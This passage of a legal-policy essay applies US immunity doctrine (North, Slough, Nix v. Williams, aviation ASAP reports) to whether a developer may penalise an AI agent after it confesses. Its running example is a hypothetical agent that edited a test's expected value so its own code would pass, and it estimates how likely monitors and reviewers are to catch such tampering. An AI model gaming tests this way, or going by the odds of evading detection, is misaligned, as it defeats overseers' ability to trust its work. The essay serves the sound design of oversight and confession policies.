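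How carefully someone reads a log can matter as much as when they read it. If staff usually clear a flagged log in a minute, and the engineer spends an hour on this one because she knows what the agent did, the developer cannot assume that routine review would have exposed the edit. A log's place in the queue is good evidence that someone would have opened it but weaker evidence that they would have understood it, as with OpenAI's alerts before the Hugging Face attack.

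Finally, suppose a reviewer had already read the log on 20 May as part of the random 1% sample. She saw the edit and recorded it as routine maintenance. After the confession, she reads the log again and decides it shows cheating. The developer found the log independently, and the confession changed only how the reviewer interpreted it. *McDaniel* lists interpreting evidence as a forbidden use. *Mariani* would probably allow it, since the government there could read protected testimony that confirmed what its witnesses had said.

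The tolerant rule depends on the evidence being judged by someone who has not heard the protected testimony, and a developer may not have such a person. A prosecutor who understands his evidence better because of protected testimony still has to persuade a jury that never heard the testimony, and the jury can acquit if the evidence is ambiguous on its own. At a developer, the reviewer who read the confession may also decide what the log proves. If she would not have concluded from the log alone that the AI cheated, she is relying on the confession itself, which even a promise of bare use immunity forbids.

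A log should also count as "already read" only if the developer saw the relevant passage. If she skimmed a log of several million tokens and the confession leads her to an edit she missed, that edit is new evidence, and she should treat the passage like an unread log.

The reviewer's note of 20 May records what she thought before anyone confessed, so it can serve the same purpose for the developer as the transcript of the first trial did in *Pantone*. If she had written "routine maintenance", a penalty in June would be hard to explain without the confession. If she had written that the agent altered the test to make its code pass, and recommended removing its write access to test files, the developer could follow that recommendation after 3 June without using the confession. But if the confession then persuaded the developer to withdraw the agent altogether, the harsher penalty would result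 from the confession, even though all the evidence was already in the file.

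## Readers who have seen the confession: United States v. North

A developer can keep a confession away from the staff who decide on penalties, just as a prosecutor can avoid reading protected testimony. But those staff usually rely on someone else to tell them what a log shows, and that person may have read the confession. The leading decisions on this problem come from the prosecution of Oliver North. His prosecutors shielded themselves very thoroughly from his protected testimony, but they lost the case because their witnesses had been exposed to it.

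### Testimony on live television

In November 1986 a Lebanese newspaper reported that the United States had secretly sold weapons to Iran. Some of the proceeds had gone to the Contras, rebels fighting in Nicaragua. North, a lieutenant colonel, had worked on these operations at the National Security Council. Two congressional committees investigated, as did Lawrence Walsh, an Independent Counsel with power to prosecute. The committees gave North use immunity, and in July 1987 he testified for six days on live television.

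According to the D.C. Circuit's *United States of America v. Oliver L. North* (1990), Walsh had warned the committees that immunity might make a prosecution impossible. When they granted it anyway, his office sealed evidence and filed it with the court before North testified, a practice lawyers call "canning". Staff worked from redacted newspaper clippings and recorded every accidental exposure to his testimony in a file. They told grand jurors to avoid the news and witnesses to answer only from their own knowledge. In May 1989 a jury convicted North on three of twelve counts: helping to obstruct Congress, destroying or altering official documents, and accepting an illegal gift of a home security system.

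Many of the witnesses had followed North's testimony closely. According to papers filed by North's lawyers, a senior Justice Department official watched it because he led the team preparing the Attorney General to testify. The Attorney General then appeared before the grand jury seven times. A CIA lawyer videotaped the testimony, annotated the transcripts and helped CIA employees prepare their own evidence. Robert McFarlane, a former National Security Advisor, had testified to Congress before North and asked to return afterwards to respond. When he did, he changed parts of his account and seemed to remember things he had earlier forgotten. He was later a key prosecution witness at North's trial.

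The trial judge, Gesell, accepted that North's testimony had refreshed the memories of a considerable number of witnesses. He thought this did not matter as long as they told the truth. He also saw no way to find out what they would have remembered without it, except perhaps by holding "a trial before the trial".

### What the D.C. Circuit decided

The D.C. Circuit set aside all three convictions by two votes to one. It held that the prosecution makes evidentiary use of immunised testimony when it calls a witness who has used that testimony to refresh his memory, focus his thoughts, organise his evidence or change his account. To show why, the court imagined a witness who has completely forgotten some events. He sits in the gallery, listens to the defendant testify under immunity, and can then describe the events to a jury. He may be telling the truth, but *Kastigar*, the court wrote, "addresses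 'use,' not 'truth,'" and the prosecution has his evidence only because of the immunised testimony.

Gesell had mainly checked whether prosecutors knew of each witness before North testified. The appeals court said he also had to examine what the witnesses said. It relied on its 1987 decision in *United States v. Rinaldi*, a heroin case. Rinaldi's co-defendant had heard some of his immunised statements and later testified to a grand jury, partly in answer to leading questions. The government said it had found her independently and that she already knew the important details. The court sent that case back because nobody had established how much she knew before she heard Rinaldi.

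The first *North* opinion left open whether prosecutors may ever make nonevidentiary use of the testimony, and if so how much. The court assumed that such use is forbidden, but found that Walsh's office had made none because its staff had had no significant exposure to the testimony. It found decisions such as *Mariani* "troubling" if they meant that prosecutors may always make such use.

If the prosecution continued, Gesell would have to hold a hearing on every witness and, if necessary, every line of evidence. The prosecution would have to show that it was more likely than not that neither the witness nor the questioner had used North's testimony. If any of the evidence failed this test, Gesell would have to order a new trial, or dismiss the indictment if the tainted evidence had gone to the grand jury, unless the error was harmless beyond a reasonable doubt.

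Walsh asked the court to reconsider, arguing that if the prosecutors were free of taint, their evidence must be independent. The same judges rejected this argument in November, in a second opinion also titled the D.C. Circuit's *United States of America v. Oliver L. North* (1990). They objected that under his rule, a witness's private lawyer could study the immunised testimony and use it to coach the witness, and the prosecution would benefit as long as it had not helped. The judges added that a witness's evidence can also derive from immunised testimony if hearing that testimony moved her to come forward.

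The second opinion also corrected a misreading of the first. The prosecution "may" meet its burden by showing that it recorded a witness's account before she was exposed to the testimony, but it can also use other methods. A judge might find that a witness who saw only a newspaper headline was unaffected. If a witness cannot tell how far the testimony influenced her, however, the doubt counts against the prosecution, which has the burden of proof.

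Gesell had told each trial witness not to answer a question unless she was sure she knew the answer independently. The D.C. Circuit did not think this was enough, noting that if such warnings worked, courts would not need the rule that keeps witnesses out of the courtroom while others testify.

### Chief Judge Wald's dissents

Chief Judge Wald thought that North had received a fair trial and that the majority was sending the case back to look for a problem nobody had found. The grand jury heard almost all the evidence on the three counts before North testified to Congress. After months with the record, Wald found only two later witnesses who could raise any difficulty, both Justice Department officials who described a meeting about a false chronology that North had helped to prepare. One of them had told the FBI about the meeting long before North testified to Congress, and both accounts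 agreed with what North said at his trial. North's lawyers had the grand jury testimony but could not identify any tainted part of it.

The majority had written that witnesses "were thoroughly soaked" in North's testimony. Wald objected to the passive because the witnesses were government officials who had exposed themselves to it. She argued that the ruling let insiders protect a colleague by watching him testify on television. She expected suspects in a national scandal to "line up" to testify to Congress, since a promise not to use their words would in practice protect them from prosecution. She also did not think that prosecutors could record everything in advance, because what one witness says often suggests new questions for another.

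In her second dissent she proposed a way to divide the burden when witnesses had exposed themselves. The prosecution would first have to show that:

- it had identified the witness without the immunised testimony;
- it had framed its questions without that testimony;
- it had told grand jury witnesses to answer only from personal knowledge;
- the judge had given the same instruction at trial;
- it had given the defence all the witness's recorded statements before trial.

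The defence would then have to produce specific evidence of taint, such as a contradiction between an early statement and a later one. If it did, the judge would hold a hearing, at which the prosecution would still have the final burden of proof. Wald also noted that courts sometimes admit a second confession even when an earlier, coerced one plainly influenced it, because the link between the two has become weak enough. She saw no obvious reason to treat immunised testimony more strictly.

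The majority answered this last point well by noting that the suspects in those cases had freely chosen to confess again, whereas North had claimed his privilege at every opportunity. Wald was more persuasive on the facts, though she read the transcripts privately, so North's lawyers had no chance to question the witnesses. McFarlane's evidence also remained a problem because, although he spoke to the grand jury before North testified, nobody had held a hearing on whether his trial evidence included anything from his revised account to Congress.

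Her practical prediction was right in this case. *Political Oversight and the Rule of Law*, an account by the losing side, the Office of Independent Counsel, says Walsh dropped the prosecution because the hearing would have been very difficult and enormously burdensome.

Much of Wald's argument depends on prosecutors being unable to control who watches television. A developer employs the reviewers and writes the instructions for any model that acts as a judge, so it can control who reads a confession. It therefore has much less excuse than Walsh did if a reviewer or model judge has seen one. Wald's division of the burden would also work badly for an agent, which has no lawyer to compare early statements with later ones.

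### A witness who says he cannot tell

The same court went further in the case of John Poindexter, North's former superior, who had also testified to Congress under immunity. North, now a witness, told the trial judge that he could not separate his own memories from what he had learned from Poindexter's testimony. He said he had seen Poindexter destroy a piece of paper, but had learned only from that testimony that it was a Finding, a document signed by the President. The judge allowed North to testify, having concluded that he was lying to help a friend.

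The appeals court reversed Poindexter's convictions. As the Office of Independent Counsel describes the ruling, the government had to show that the testimony had not influenced the witnesses' thinking, even in ways they could not "consciously account" for. A court could not conclude that North's memory was untainted just because it disbelieved his claim to the contrary. Chief Judge Mikva, dissenting in part, said that under this ruling all future witnesses needed was "a well timed case of amnesia".

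Mikva's complaint is fair, since a witness should not be able to disqualify himself by lying. But an honest witness may also be wrong about what influenced him, and so may someone reviewing a log. A reviewer who says "I put the confession out of my mind" may be sincere but mistaken, so a developer cannot learn much by asking her.

### From *North* to *Slough*

On 16 September 2007, guards from the private security company Blackwater opened fire in Nisur Square in Baghdad, killing 14 Iraqi civilians and wounding 20. State Department investigators interviewed the guards within hours. Two days later the guards wrote statements on a form stating that they could be dismissed for refusing, and that neither the statements nor evidence gained from them would be used in a criminal case. Somebody leaked the written statements, and ABC News quoted from them that month. Several guards who became prosecution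 witnesses read the statements in the press.

The Justice Department appointed a lawyer, Raymond Hulser, to keep the statements away from the trial team. He warned that even talking to the State Department's lead investigator was risky, because the statements might have influenced "his thought processes, the focus of his investigation, what he looked at and when". The trial team interviewed that investigator anyway, along with the agents who had questioned the guards. The lead prosecutor later testified that he had not read two of Hulser's emails. When the team realised that the first grand jury might have heard tainted evidence, it gave a second grand jury redacted transcripts of the same witnesses' testimony.

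In *United States of America v. Paul A. Slough et al*, a judge of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia dismissed the charges against all five defendants after a three-week hearing with 25 witnesses. He found that the government had used the defendants' statements to decide whom to charge, form its theory of the case, develop leads and obtain the indictment. The statements had also influenced some of what the key witnesses said. He called many of the prosecutors' and investigators' explanations "contradictory, unbelievable and lacking in credibility".

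Williams (2011), in *United States v. Slough*, reversed for four of the defendants. (The government had itself moved to drop the charges against the fifth.) The appeals court did not find that the evidence was clean. It held that the judge had applied *North* too bluntly, in four ways:

- He excluded whole witnesses, and the whole of one guard's journal, when at most some parts were tainted. A detail that appears nowhere in the immunised statements cannot have come from them, although the statements might still have prompted the witness to speak.
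- He ignored other sources. Early news reports that the convoy had come under attack drew on all 19 guards' accounts and on Blackwater's own representatives, as well as on the defendants.
- He excluded the journal because the news reports were "a cause" of the guard's writing it. He should have asked whether the guard would probably have written it anyway.
- He assumed that evidence tainted by one defendant's statement was tainted for all of them.

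Williams repeated *Kastigar*'s ban on using compelled statements as leads or to focus an investigation, but held that a judge has to identify what role each statement played. The district judge had said only that the first interviews must have guided the investigation, which was too vague. Investigators could have decided to look for shell casings because of bullet marks and the positions of damaged cars, without any help from the guards. If the statements did lead to physical evidence that prosecutors presented to the grand jury, that was an evidentiary use.

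The court treated the decision to prosecute differently. The judge had found that two defendants' statements motivated the decision to charge them, and the government did not dispute this on appeal. The court therefore had to settle part of what *North* had left open, and it held that defendants cannot challenge a decision to indict on the ground that it is linked to immunised statements. In the D.C. Circuit, a prosecutor may charge someone partly because of what that person said under immunity but may not search for evidence because of it. Williams accepted that prosecutors could comply with a stricter rule by keeping the testimony from whoever makes charging decisions, but he did not want judges to examine how prosecutors choose their cases.

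### Reviewers, summaries and model judges

*North* does not apply to the text of a log that the agent cannot edit, because a confession cannot change that text the way it can refresh a witness's memory. But staff who decide on a penalty will rarely read millions of tokens. They will rely on a label ("test tampering, severity high"), a summary or an engineer's explanation, and whoever produces it is in much the same position as a witness. If that person has read the confession, it may have shaped what they report.

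This affects how we should classify the reviewer's use of the confession. Courts call it nonevidentiary use when a prosecutor interprets evidence in light of protected testimony, and most of them tolerate some of it. But a reviewer who interprets a log in light of the confession and reports her conclusion as a finding has let the confession shape evidence that someone else will rely on, which *North* treats as evidentiary use.

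The confession can also influence a reader who has not seen it. If a model that has seen the confession summarises the log, a reviewer who reads only the summary is like a witness whose lawyer has studied the testimony for her. Deleting every mention of the confession from the summary would not solve this, because the confession may already have determined which of several hundred tool calls the summary describes. A rubric can have the same effect. If an engineer who has read the confession asks a model judge "Did the agent alter a test so that its own code would pass?", she is asking a leading question like those in *Rinaldi*.

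A developer has a large advantage over Walsh because it can replace its readers. Nobody else could remember McFarlane's conversations, but a developer can give the log to a new reviewer or rerun a model judge without the confession in its input. It can then compare what a reader concludes with the protected statement to what the same reader would have concluded without it, which Gesell thought impossible. Leaving the confession out is also better than instructing the model to disregard it, because that kind of warning failed in *North*.

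However, the fresh copy must be unexposed to the confession. If the developer has trained the judge on past confessions, or used examples from them to tune its instructions, removing one confession from the input will not remove that confession's influence.

### One tool call and two readers

Suppose the random 1% sample draws the log of 12 May on 4 June, the day after the confession, so the developer finds it independently. The log contains a tool call that changes the expected value in a test from 30 to 31. The code being tested calculates how many days a customer has to return a product. The agent's note reads "count includes the first day", and the specification does not settle whether it should. The agent might have corrected a mistaken test, or it might have changed the test because its code gave the wrong answer.

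Two reviewers each estimate the probability that the edit was cheating. The developer considers a penalty only at 70% or above. The first reviewer has read the confession, "I altered the test so that my code would pass", and estimates 90%. The second has seen only the log and the specification, and estimates 40%.

If both reviewers read the log itself in the same way, we can calculate how much weight the first gave to the confession. A probability of 40% is odds of 2 to 3, and 90% is odds of 9 to 1, so she must have multiplied the odds by 9 ÷ (2/3), or 13.5. This means she treated the confession as 13.5 times as likely if the agent had cheated as if it had not. That may be reasonable, but her 90% then rests largely on the confession.

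A single disagreement can't establish this, because the first reviewer might just be stricter. To check, the developer can give both reviewers the same 20 edits to test files: this one and 19 from runs that no agent has confessed to. If their scores differ by about 5 points on the other 19 and by 50 on this one, strictness is a poor explanation. The other edits also keep the second reviewer from guessing that somebody picked this one out for a reason. The test is easier with a model judge, because the developer can have it score the call 20 times with the confession and 20 times without it, then compare the gap with the ordinary variation between repeated scores.

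The gap shows that the confession changed the score, not that the second reviewer is right. If the confession is honest, the first reviewer is closer to the truth. The developer can use the first reviewer's score when repairing the code, but for a penalty it should use the score from the second reviewer, who has not seen the confession.

| Score without the confession | Score with it | What follows for a penalty |
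|---|---|---|
| 40% | 90% | None, because only the confession takes the score past 70% |
| 85% | 92% | The developer can rely on the 85% |
| 40% | 45% | None on either reading |
| 80% | 20% | None, because the agent's account clears it |

The last row could arise if the agent had explained that a user told it to change the value. A developer who has promised not to use a confession against an agent can still use it in the agent's favour.

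Following *Slough*, the developer has to set aside only the first reviewer's conclusion about why the agent changed 30 to 31. Both reviewers will agree that the agent made the change, when it did so, and what its note said, and those findings do not depend on the confession. If the first reviewer also noticed that the agent had deleted a backup file, which the confession did not mention, the content of that finding is her own. But the developer would still need to ask whether the reviewer would have read that far into the log if she had not already known that the agent had something to confess.

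## Proving where a search came from

A reviewer who has never seen the agent's confession can judge the log of 12 May fairly, but she probably doesn't know why somebody gave it to her. The developer has to be able to show why. In *Murray*, the judges considered what had prompted a search and what had persuaded the magistrate, and they relied largely on officers' accounts of their own motives. A developer can provide better evidence, because most of the steps between a confession and the opening of a log go through software that can record them.

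### Records to keep

The engineer opened the log on 3 June. To show why, the developer would need at least these records (the times are invented):

| What to record | Entry for 3 June | What it helps to settle |
|---|---|---|
| Time of each query and each opening of a log | 14:10 | Whether the search came before or after the confession |
| Exact text of the query | The identifier of the run of 12 May | How much the searcher already knew |
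| Who or what issued it | The engineer's account, not a scheduled program | Whether a person chose this log |
| What that person had read | The confession, at 13:52 | Whether the confession could have influenced her |
| Audits planned before the confession | The random 1% sample | What would have happened without the confession |

The text of the query is often the most revealing entry. If an engineer searches for one identifier out of a million, and no earlier search had returned it, she must have learned it from another source. A query for all runs that changed a test file reveals less, since she might have thought of it herself. When a program issues the query, the developer also needs to know who last changed the program's settings and what that person had read.

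The hardest thing to record is what somebody has read. The developer can keep confessions in a separate store that logs every reader, then compare that list with the people who opened logs. The list would miss anyone who heard about a confession in conversation, which was a problem in the D.C. Circuit's *United States v. Kilroy* (1994). William Kilroy, an insurance broker, had confessed to embezzling from a pension fund and then received a promise of use immunity for what he had said. James Pitt, a civil investigator, later read the FBI's records of Kilroy's statements. Pitt apparently put his own summary in an envelope, in a file that the criminal investigator could not access. But a few days after reading the records, he met that investigator in a hallway and gave him "a summary of some of the stuff I looked at". At the hearing, Pitt could recall only one specific detail of what he had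 told the investigator.

The developer also controls the file that contains its audit schedule, and could rewrite it after a confession. To show that it hasn't, the developer can compute a cryptographic hash of the schedule and the monitor's settings before it asks for any confessions, and send the hash to an outsider. A hash is a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, so the outsider can later check that the schedule is the original without having seen it in advance.

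### What existing tools keep

Storage services and databases can generally record which account read a file and when, and many can record the text of a query. These records cover the first three rows of the table, provided the developer has switched logging on and its engineers don't share an account. They don't show what a person had read elsewhere or why she ran the query.

Researchers designed tools for analysing AI logs to answer questions other than where a search came from. The logs that Dubois and colleagues describe record the run itself, not who opened the log afterwards. Their worked example does preserve the search, as a few lines of code that specify the phrases to find and the filter that selected the transcripts. They also advise readers to note any patterns they see and where, since the notes may shape later searches. Dated notes could show that an engineer thought of a query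 before the confession.

Kirgis and colleagues recommend storing a grader's input, rubric and decision along with the work it graded. A developer that kept the same records for its monitor could check whether the confession was in a model judge's input. But it could not tell from the rubric alone whether somebody had written the rubric with the confession in mind.

Informal exploration is harder to trace. Dubois and colleagues describe copying a transcript into a chat window and asking a model why the agent failed. The log store would record, at most, that someone had opened the transcript, and the question would be in the chat history, if anyone saved that history.

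### Who has to prove it

The developer should have to prove that a log is independent of a confession. It holds the records, and the agent cannot inspect them.

*Kilroy* supports this, because Kilroy's immunity came from a plea agreement and not from a court order under the immunity statute. Someone who claims that the other side broke an agreement normally has to prove it, and the D.C. Circuit accepted that Kilroy had this burden in theory. But it held that a promise of use immunity in effect carries *Kastigar*'s burden with it, so the government still had to show that its evidence was independent. (The court also read "use immunity" in such an agreement as covering derivative use, unless something indicates otherwise.)

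The judges disagreed about what to do when the records are incomplete. The investigation of Kilroy began with an audit of an organisation's pension fund, which the organisation's controller, James Kim, ordered in 1985. A few weeks earlier, the *Baltimore Sun* had reported Kilroy's indictment in another case. The government accepted that this indictment was based on protected statements. Kim had since died, and nobody could establish whether he had read the article. The majority upheld a finding that he had not known about the other case. An investigator had testified that regulations required an outside audit once the pension plan reached 100 participants, which it did in 1984 or 1985. The majority added that even if the article had made Kim suspicious, this would not have been a "use" of Kilroy's statements.

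Judge Silberman, dissenting, called the missing explanation a "failure of the government's proof". The government had not called Kim's colleagues to testify or offered evidence of what the Labor Department normally did with complaints like this one. He suggested that a standing practice of investigating every loss above a certain amount might have made a difference.

Silberman's approach suits a developer better than the majority's. The government had no control over Kim's death, but a developer chooses whether to record who opens its logs and why. If it has no record of why someone opened the log of 12 May, it should treat the log as protected.

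### What happened and what would have happened

If the access records show that the engineer followed the confession to the log, the developer cannot claim an independent source. It might still argue inevitable discovery, meaning that it would have found the log anyway. In *United States v. Leake* (1996), the Sixth Circuit described this argument as "conceptually more problematic" because a court has to deduce what would have happened instead of evaluating what did.

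The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Nix v. Williams* (1984). In December 1968 a ten-year-old girl disappeared in Des Moines, Iowa. The police promised the suspect's lawyers that they would not question him during a long drive, but a detective appealed to his conscience in the car, and he led them to her body. Two hundred volunteers had been searching the area in a grid. One team was two and a half miles from the body when the organisers suspended the search because the suspect had agreed to help. According to testimony, the volunteers would have needed another three to five hours to find it.

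The Court allowed evidence about the body, although the police had found it through the suspect's unlawfully obtained statements. The prosecution had to prove by a preponderance of the evidence (that is, as more likely than not) that the volunteers would have found the body. The majority thought this ordinary standard was enough because the question depended on "demonstrated historical facts" that a court could check. Justice Stevens agreed about the standard but stressed that the prosecution had to bear the risk of any uncertainty its own violation had created. Justice Brennan, joined by Justice Marshall, wanted clear and convincing evidence because finding what would have happened differs in kind from finding what did happen.

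Later courts have found it hard to reconcile "inevitable" with "more likely than not". In the Second Circuit's *United States v. Cabassa* (1995), drug agents forced their way into an apartment while colleagues were still preparing a warrant application. The court was willing to assume that a judge would probably have issued a warrant and that the drugs would probably still have been there. It still excluded the evidence, because either prediction could be wrong and the two chances of error combined.

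The Second Circuit's *United States v. Stokes* (2013) requires a "high level of confidence" about every step, judged from the situation just before the unlawful search. Police had entered a motel room without a warrant and found a bag of guns. Prosecutors argued that Stokes would have carried the guns out past the police or left them for the cleaners to find. But he shared the room with a companion who might have removed them. The court contrasted these guesses with more typical cases, which rely on a standard procedure or an investigation already under way.

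It seems best to use two standards of proof for logs. "More likely than not" is adequate for claims about what did happen, which can usually be checked against access records. If the developer instead makes a claim about what would have happened without the confession, it should need high confidence in the whole sequence of events, because it is asking to use logs it in fact found through the confession.

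If the promise copies *Kastigar*, the developer may not be able to rely even on inevitable discovery. Silberman thought *Kastigar* required proof that the evidence actually came from an independent source, not just that the government "would have" found it. But the majority in *Nix* cited *Kastigar* for the principle that the government should end up in the same position as if nothing had gone wrong. A developer that wants to rely on inevitable discovery should therefore say so in its promise.

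### Running the old monitor again

The judges in *Nix* could not send the volunteers out again to see whether they would find the body without the suspect's help. They had to rely on the organiser's testimony that he would have extended the grid into the next county. A developer can come much closer to repeating its search. The log has not changed, and a copy of the monitor from 2 June has never been exposed to the confession. It can therefore run the old monitor again and see whether it finds the log. (This re-run test is a proposal made here, not one taken from a court or a published guide.)

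Suppose, then, that the developer does have a monitor. On the 15th of each month, a model judge goes through the previous month's logs and puts suspicious ones in a queue for staff. When the agent confessed on 3 June, the judge had not yet reached the logs from May. The developer would carry out the test as follows:

1. Restore the monitor as it was on 2 June, with the same model, rubric, threshold and filters.
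2. Give it the May logs as they would have stood on 15 June, without the confession or anything that staff wrote because of it.
3. Run it 20 times, having fixed that number in advance.
4. Count how often the log of 12 May enters the queue.

The repetition is necessary because a model judge can score the same log differently each time. Kirgis and colleagues list such "stochastic judges" among the sources of variance in grading. If the monitor queues every log above a fixed score, the developer only has to score this one log 20 times. If it queues the 500 most suspicious logs, the developer also needs the other logs' scores.

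The test makes sense only if the monitor had not yet read the log. If the monitor had read it in May without flagging it, the developer would already know that the monitor missed it. Rerunning the judge until it flagged the log would replace that real result with a more convenient one.

### Whether 60% is enough

If the old monitor queues the log in 12 of the 20 runs (60%), the developer can argue that the monitor would more likely than not have found it.

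Twenty runs give only a rough estimate. The 95% confidence interval is about 39% to 78%, and a monitor with a 50% chance of flagging this log on each run would have about a 25% chance of flagging it in 12 or more of 20 runs. The developer could easily improve the estimate by running the judge more times. If the judge queued the log in 120 of 200 runs, the interval would narrow to about 53% to 67%.

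More runs would not solve the problem in *Cabassa*, because the queue is only the first step. Suppose that staff open 80% of queued logs before the developer deletes them, and that 70% of reviewers who don't know about the confession would recognise this edit as cheating. If the log has a 60% chance of being queued, the chance that the developer would have found the misconduct is 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.7, or about 34%, even though each step is more likely than not.

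The answer also depends on the audit schedule. If the monitor would have made two passes over the May logs before 10 August, the chance that at least one would have queued the log is 1 − 0.4², or 84%. So the developer must be able to show that the second pass was already on the schedule on 2 June.

I don't think 60% would be enough even if it were the figure for the whole sequence. The agent would have had a 40% chance of escaping detection if it had stayed silent, and it loses that chance by confessing if the developer may use any log it would probably have found. A developer that wants a fixed threshold should set it much higher, perhaps at 95%, although the exact number is a judgement. A high threshold errs in the agent's favour, since an agent that had a 60% chance of exposure would then face none.

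The developer could avoid choosing a threshold by re-running the whole monitoring and review process once and accepting the result. The old monitor would make its scheduled passes, and the log would join the review queue. If its turn came before the deletion date, a reviewer who didn't know about the confession would read it, and the developer could use the log only if the reviewer recognised the cheating. If the re-run is faithful, the agent is as likely to be exposed as if it had stayed silent, which is the aim of *Kastigar*. Two agents that did the same thing might be treated differently by chance, but that would also have been true if neither had confessed. An outsider should start the run, because a developer acting alone could repeat it until it got the result it wanted.

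### What would spoil the test

The most obvious danger is that the monitor has learned from the confession. After 3 June, the developer might add "changing an expected value so that code passes" to the rubric, or train the judge on this case. The First Circuit begins its analysis of inevitable discovery by asking whether the lawful route was truly independent, and a monitor improved in this way is not independent of the confession. The developer needs to keep the old version of the monitor, including the model behind it, because a replacement model might have given a different answer.

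Queries written with hindsight cause a similar problem. An engineer who knows that the agent changed 30 to 31 can search for every edit that raises an expected value by one, and she will find the log every time. Anyone who knows what a log contains can write a query that returns it, so the test should include only queries that were already running or scheduled on 2 June. This is stricter than some courts require. Farb's *The Inevitable Discovery Exception to the Exclusionary Rule* describes a state court that decided case by case and did not always insist on an investigation already under way. But police who follow up a lead may find nothing, whereas an engineer who has already seen the log can make her query as precise as she likes.

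Deleted logs can distort the result too. In *Nix*, the trial court found that freezing weather would have preserved the body until the volunteers arrived, but a log store that deletes logs after 90 days changes daily. By 1 September, the developer would have deleted every log from before 3 June, except the 12 May log if it had kept that one because of the confession. A monitor that queues the 500 most suspicious logs would then almost certainly choose it, because nearly all the logs it was ranked against would be gone. The developer needs a copy of the May logs, or at least their scores. Filters also matter. Dubois and colleagues removed incomplete runs before their analysis, and if the old monitor did the same, a run that crashed halfway would never have reached the judge.

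The re-run must also use the review time that staff would actually have spent. In *United States v. Heath*, the appeals court sent the case back because nobody had established whether officers would have arrested a man on grounds they had, and it was not enough that they could have. Likewise, if a developer's written plan calls for staff to read every queued log, but they read only a quarter of them in earlier months, the developer should use that figure. A log with a 60% chance of entering the queue would then have a 15% chance that anyone reads it.

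Finally, a developer could run the test several times with slightly different settings and report only the best result. Suppose the old monitor would queue the log 40% of the time. The chance of it queuing the log at least 12 times in a single test of 20 runs is only about 6%, but the chance of that happening in at least one of ten such tests is about 44%. The developer therefore has to record every re-run as carefully as its searches, including re-runs that failed to find the log.

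## Possible rules and their effect on reporting

Re-running an old monitor for every confession takes a lot of work, and an agent deciding whether to confess can't know what the result will be. A developer could instead announce a fixed rule in advance. Aviation regulators, lawmakers and prosecutors have had to write such rules for people, because they wanted reports that might lead to other evidence.

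### Reports by airline staff

Under the Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP), pilots, mechanics and other employees of participating companies can report safety problems, including their own violations, to their employer and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). A committee reviews each report, with members from the company, the FAA and the employees' union or group, if there is one. If the members cannot agree about a possible violation, the FAA member decides.

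The FAA circular *Aviation Safety Action Program* (2020) calls a report "sole-source" when "all evidence of the event available is predicated on the ASAP report". A report is not sole-source if evidence such as a hotline complaint or an incident report came to light without it. The definition depends on how the evidence was found, not on when it was recorded. The agent's confession of 3 June would probably be sole-source, even though the log dates from 12 May. The confession would not be sole-source if a customer had already complained about the faulty code.

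The sole-source label mainly affects late reports. The committee can hold a delay against an employee unless the report is sole-source. That seems sensible, because someone who reports an error after air traffic control has noticed it may only be trying to avoid punishment, while a late report of something nobody else knows about is still useful. Once the committee accepts a report, whether or not it is sole-source, the FAA takes no action against the employee, and the committee's FAA member takes over any enforcement investigation already open.

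Employers have more freedom than the FAA. A company cannot discipline an employee based on the report, but it can use information it obtained independently.

The committee has to exclude some reports. If a report appears to involve crime, drugs, alcohol or deliberate falsification, the FAA can use all of it as evidence. For other reckless or intentional violations, the FAA can use only its "knowledge of the event" from the report, which includes the date, flight number, tail number and apparent violation, to start what the circular calls an "independent investigation". By the reasoning in *Murray*, this investigation is not independent, since the report prompted it and showed investigators where to look. A developer following the same rule would give its investigators the run's identifier and the fact that the agent altered a test, and withhold only the agent's explanation.

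The exclusion would apply to the running example if the agent knew it was not allowed to alter tests. ASAP mainly protects people who make mistakes, so a developer that copied the circular would exclude many confessions to deliberate misconduct, which are the ones it most needs.

The FAA also treats retraining as an alternative to punishment. The committee can require an employee to retrain or retake an examination, and the company should keep this out of her personnel file. She loses the protection if she does not complete what the committee requires. A pilot who retrains keeps her licence and her job, so she has little reason to hide a mistake to avoid retraining. A model's position may be different, because retraining can change whatever led it to act as it did, including its willingness to confess.

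The evidence that ASAP increases reporting is suggestive but weak. According to AviationPros' *Looking for the Big ASAP Success Story*, employees filed about 220,000 reports in the four years from October 2008, and the total was growing by 20% a year. A similar programme for air traffic controllers had received more than 48,000 reports since 2008, and over 60% of controllers had filed at least one, according to the Flight Safety Foundation's *Partners and Programs*. These figures show that people use the schemes, but not how many would have reported under a narrower promise. Some of the growth may also have come from more companies joining.

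Broad protection also has critics. AVweb's *Report Critiques FAA Oversight Of Aviation Safety Action Program* describes an inspector general's finding that poor guidance had allowed inconsistent use and potential abuse of the programme (ASAP). The inspector general wanted the FAA to tell employees that ASAP was not an amnesty. The FAA has nevertheless continued to extend the programme, and its *Expansion of Aviation Safety Action Program to Support Corporate Safety Management Systems* (2026) lets corporations set up a version that covers their corporate safety systems.

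### Medical records and proffer letters

The federal patient-safety law of 2005 protects reports that hospitals and other providers prepare for a patient safety organisation, a body that collects and analyses them. Under the U.S. Code, these reports are privileged, with some exceptions, so courts cannot admit them as evidence or order a provider to hand them over, and disciplinary bodies cannot use them. The privilege also covers material that reveals that someone made a report.

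The protection does not cover a patient's medical record or "any other original patient or provider record". A provider also cannot protect a record by sending in a copy, because the copy "shall not by reason of its reporting be considered patient safety work product". The Federal Register's *Patient Safety and Quality Improvement* (2008), which published the government's rule under the law, adds that providers can in most instances still use original records to meet their other reporting duties.

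The patient-safety law leaves original records unprotected, but it also keeps the report itself from most people who might penalise the provider. A patient's lawyer can obtain the medical record, but usually not the report that would show her which page to read. The medical rule seems to strongly support using the log of 12 May, which is an original record that exists separately from the confession. However, the developer in the running example both receives the confession and decides on the penalty, so leaving the log unprotected has a much greater effect. A developer could safely copy the medical rule only if it kept both the confession and the fact that the agent had confessed from everyone who might penalise the agent.

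Prosecutors often make a narrower promise than either of these schemes offers. A suspect considering whether to cooperate can sign a proffer letter, which sets the terms on which he will talk. Avergun and Cohan explain in a law-firm guide that most such agreements let the government follow leads from his statements and use any new evidence against him. Some prosecutors' offices also reserve the right to use the statements themselves to rebut a contradictory defence at trial.

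The letter in *United States v. Otunyo* (D.D.C.) is typical. Prosecutors promised not to use Kelvin Otunyo's statements "directly against" him, but they "may make derivative use of and may pursue any investigative leads". A prosecutor explained to him that if, for example, he admitted to burying a body in his garden, they could not use the admission, but they could dig up the body and use the fingerprints on his shovel. Rogers's murder-weapon example in *Ponds* has almost the same facts but the opposite result, entirely because the suspect spoke on different terms.

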